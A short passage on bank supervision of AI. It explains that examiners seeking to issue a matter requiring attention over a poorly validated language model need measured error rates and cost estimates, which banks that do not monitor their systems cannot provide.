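But the banks' complaint is partly justified, because supervisors have published little evidence that better processes lead to fewer errors. An examiner who wants to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) over a poorly validated language model will usually have to connect the weakness to likely losses or a broken law. To do that, the examiner needs measured error rates and an estimate of what each error costs, which a bank that does not monitor its system cannot provide.
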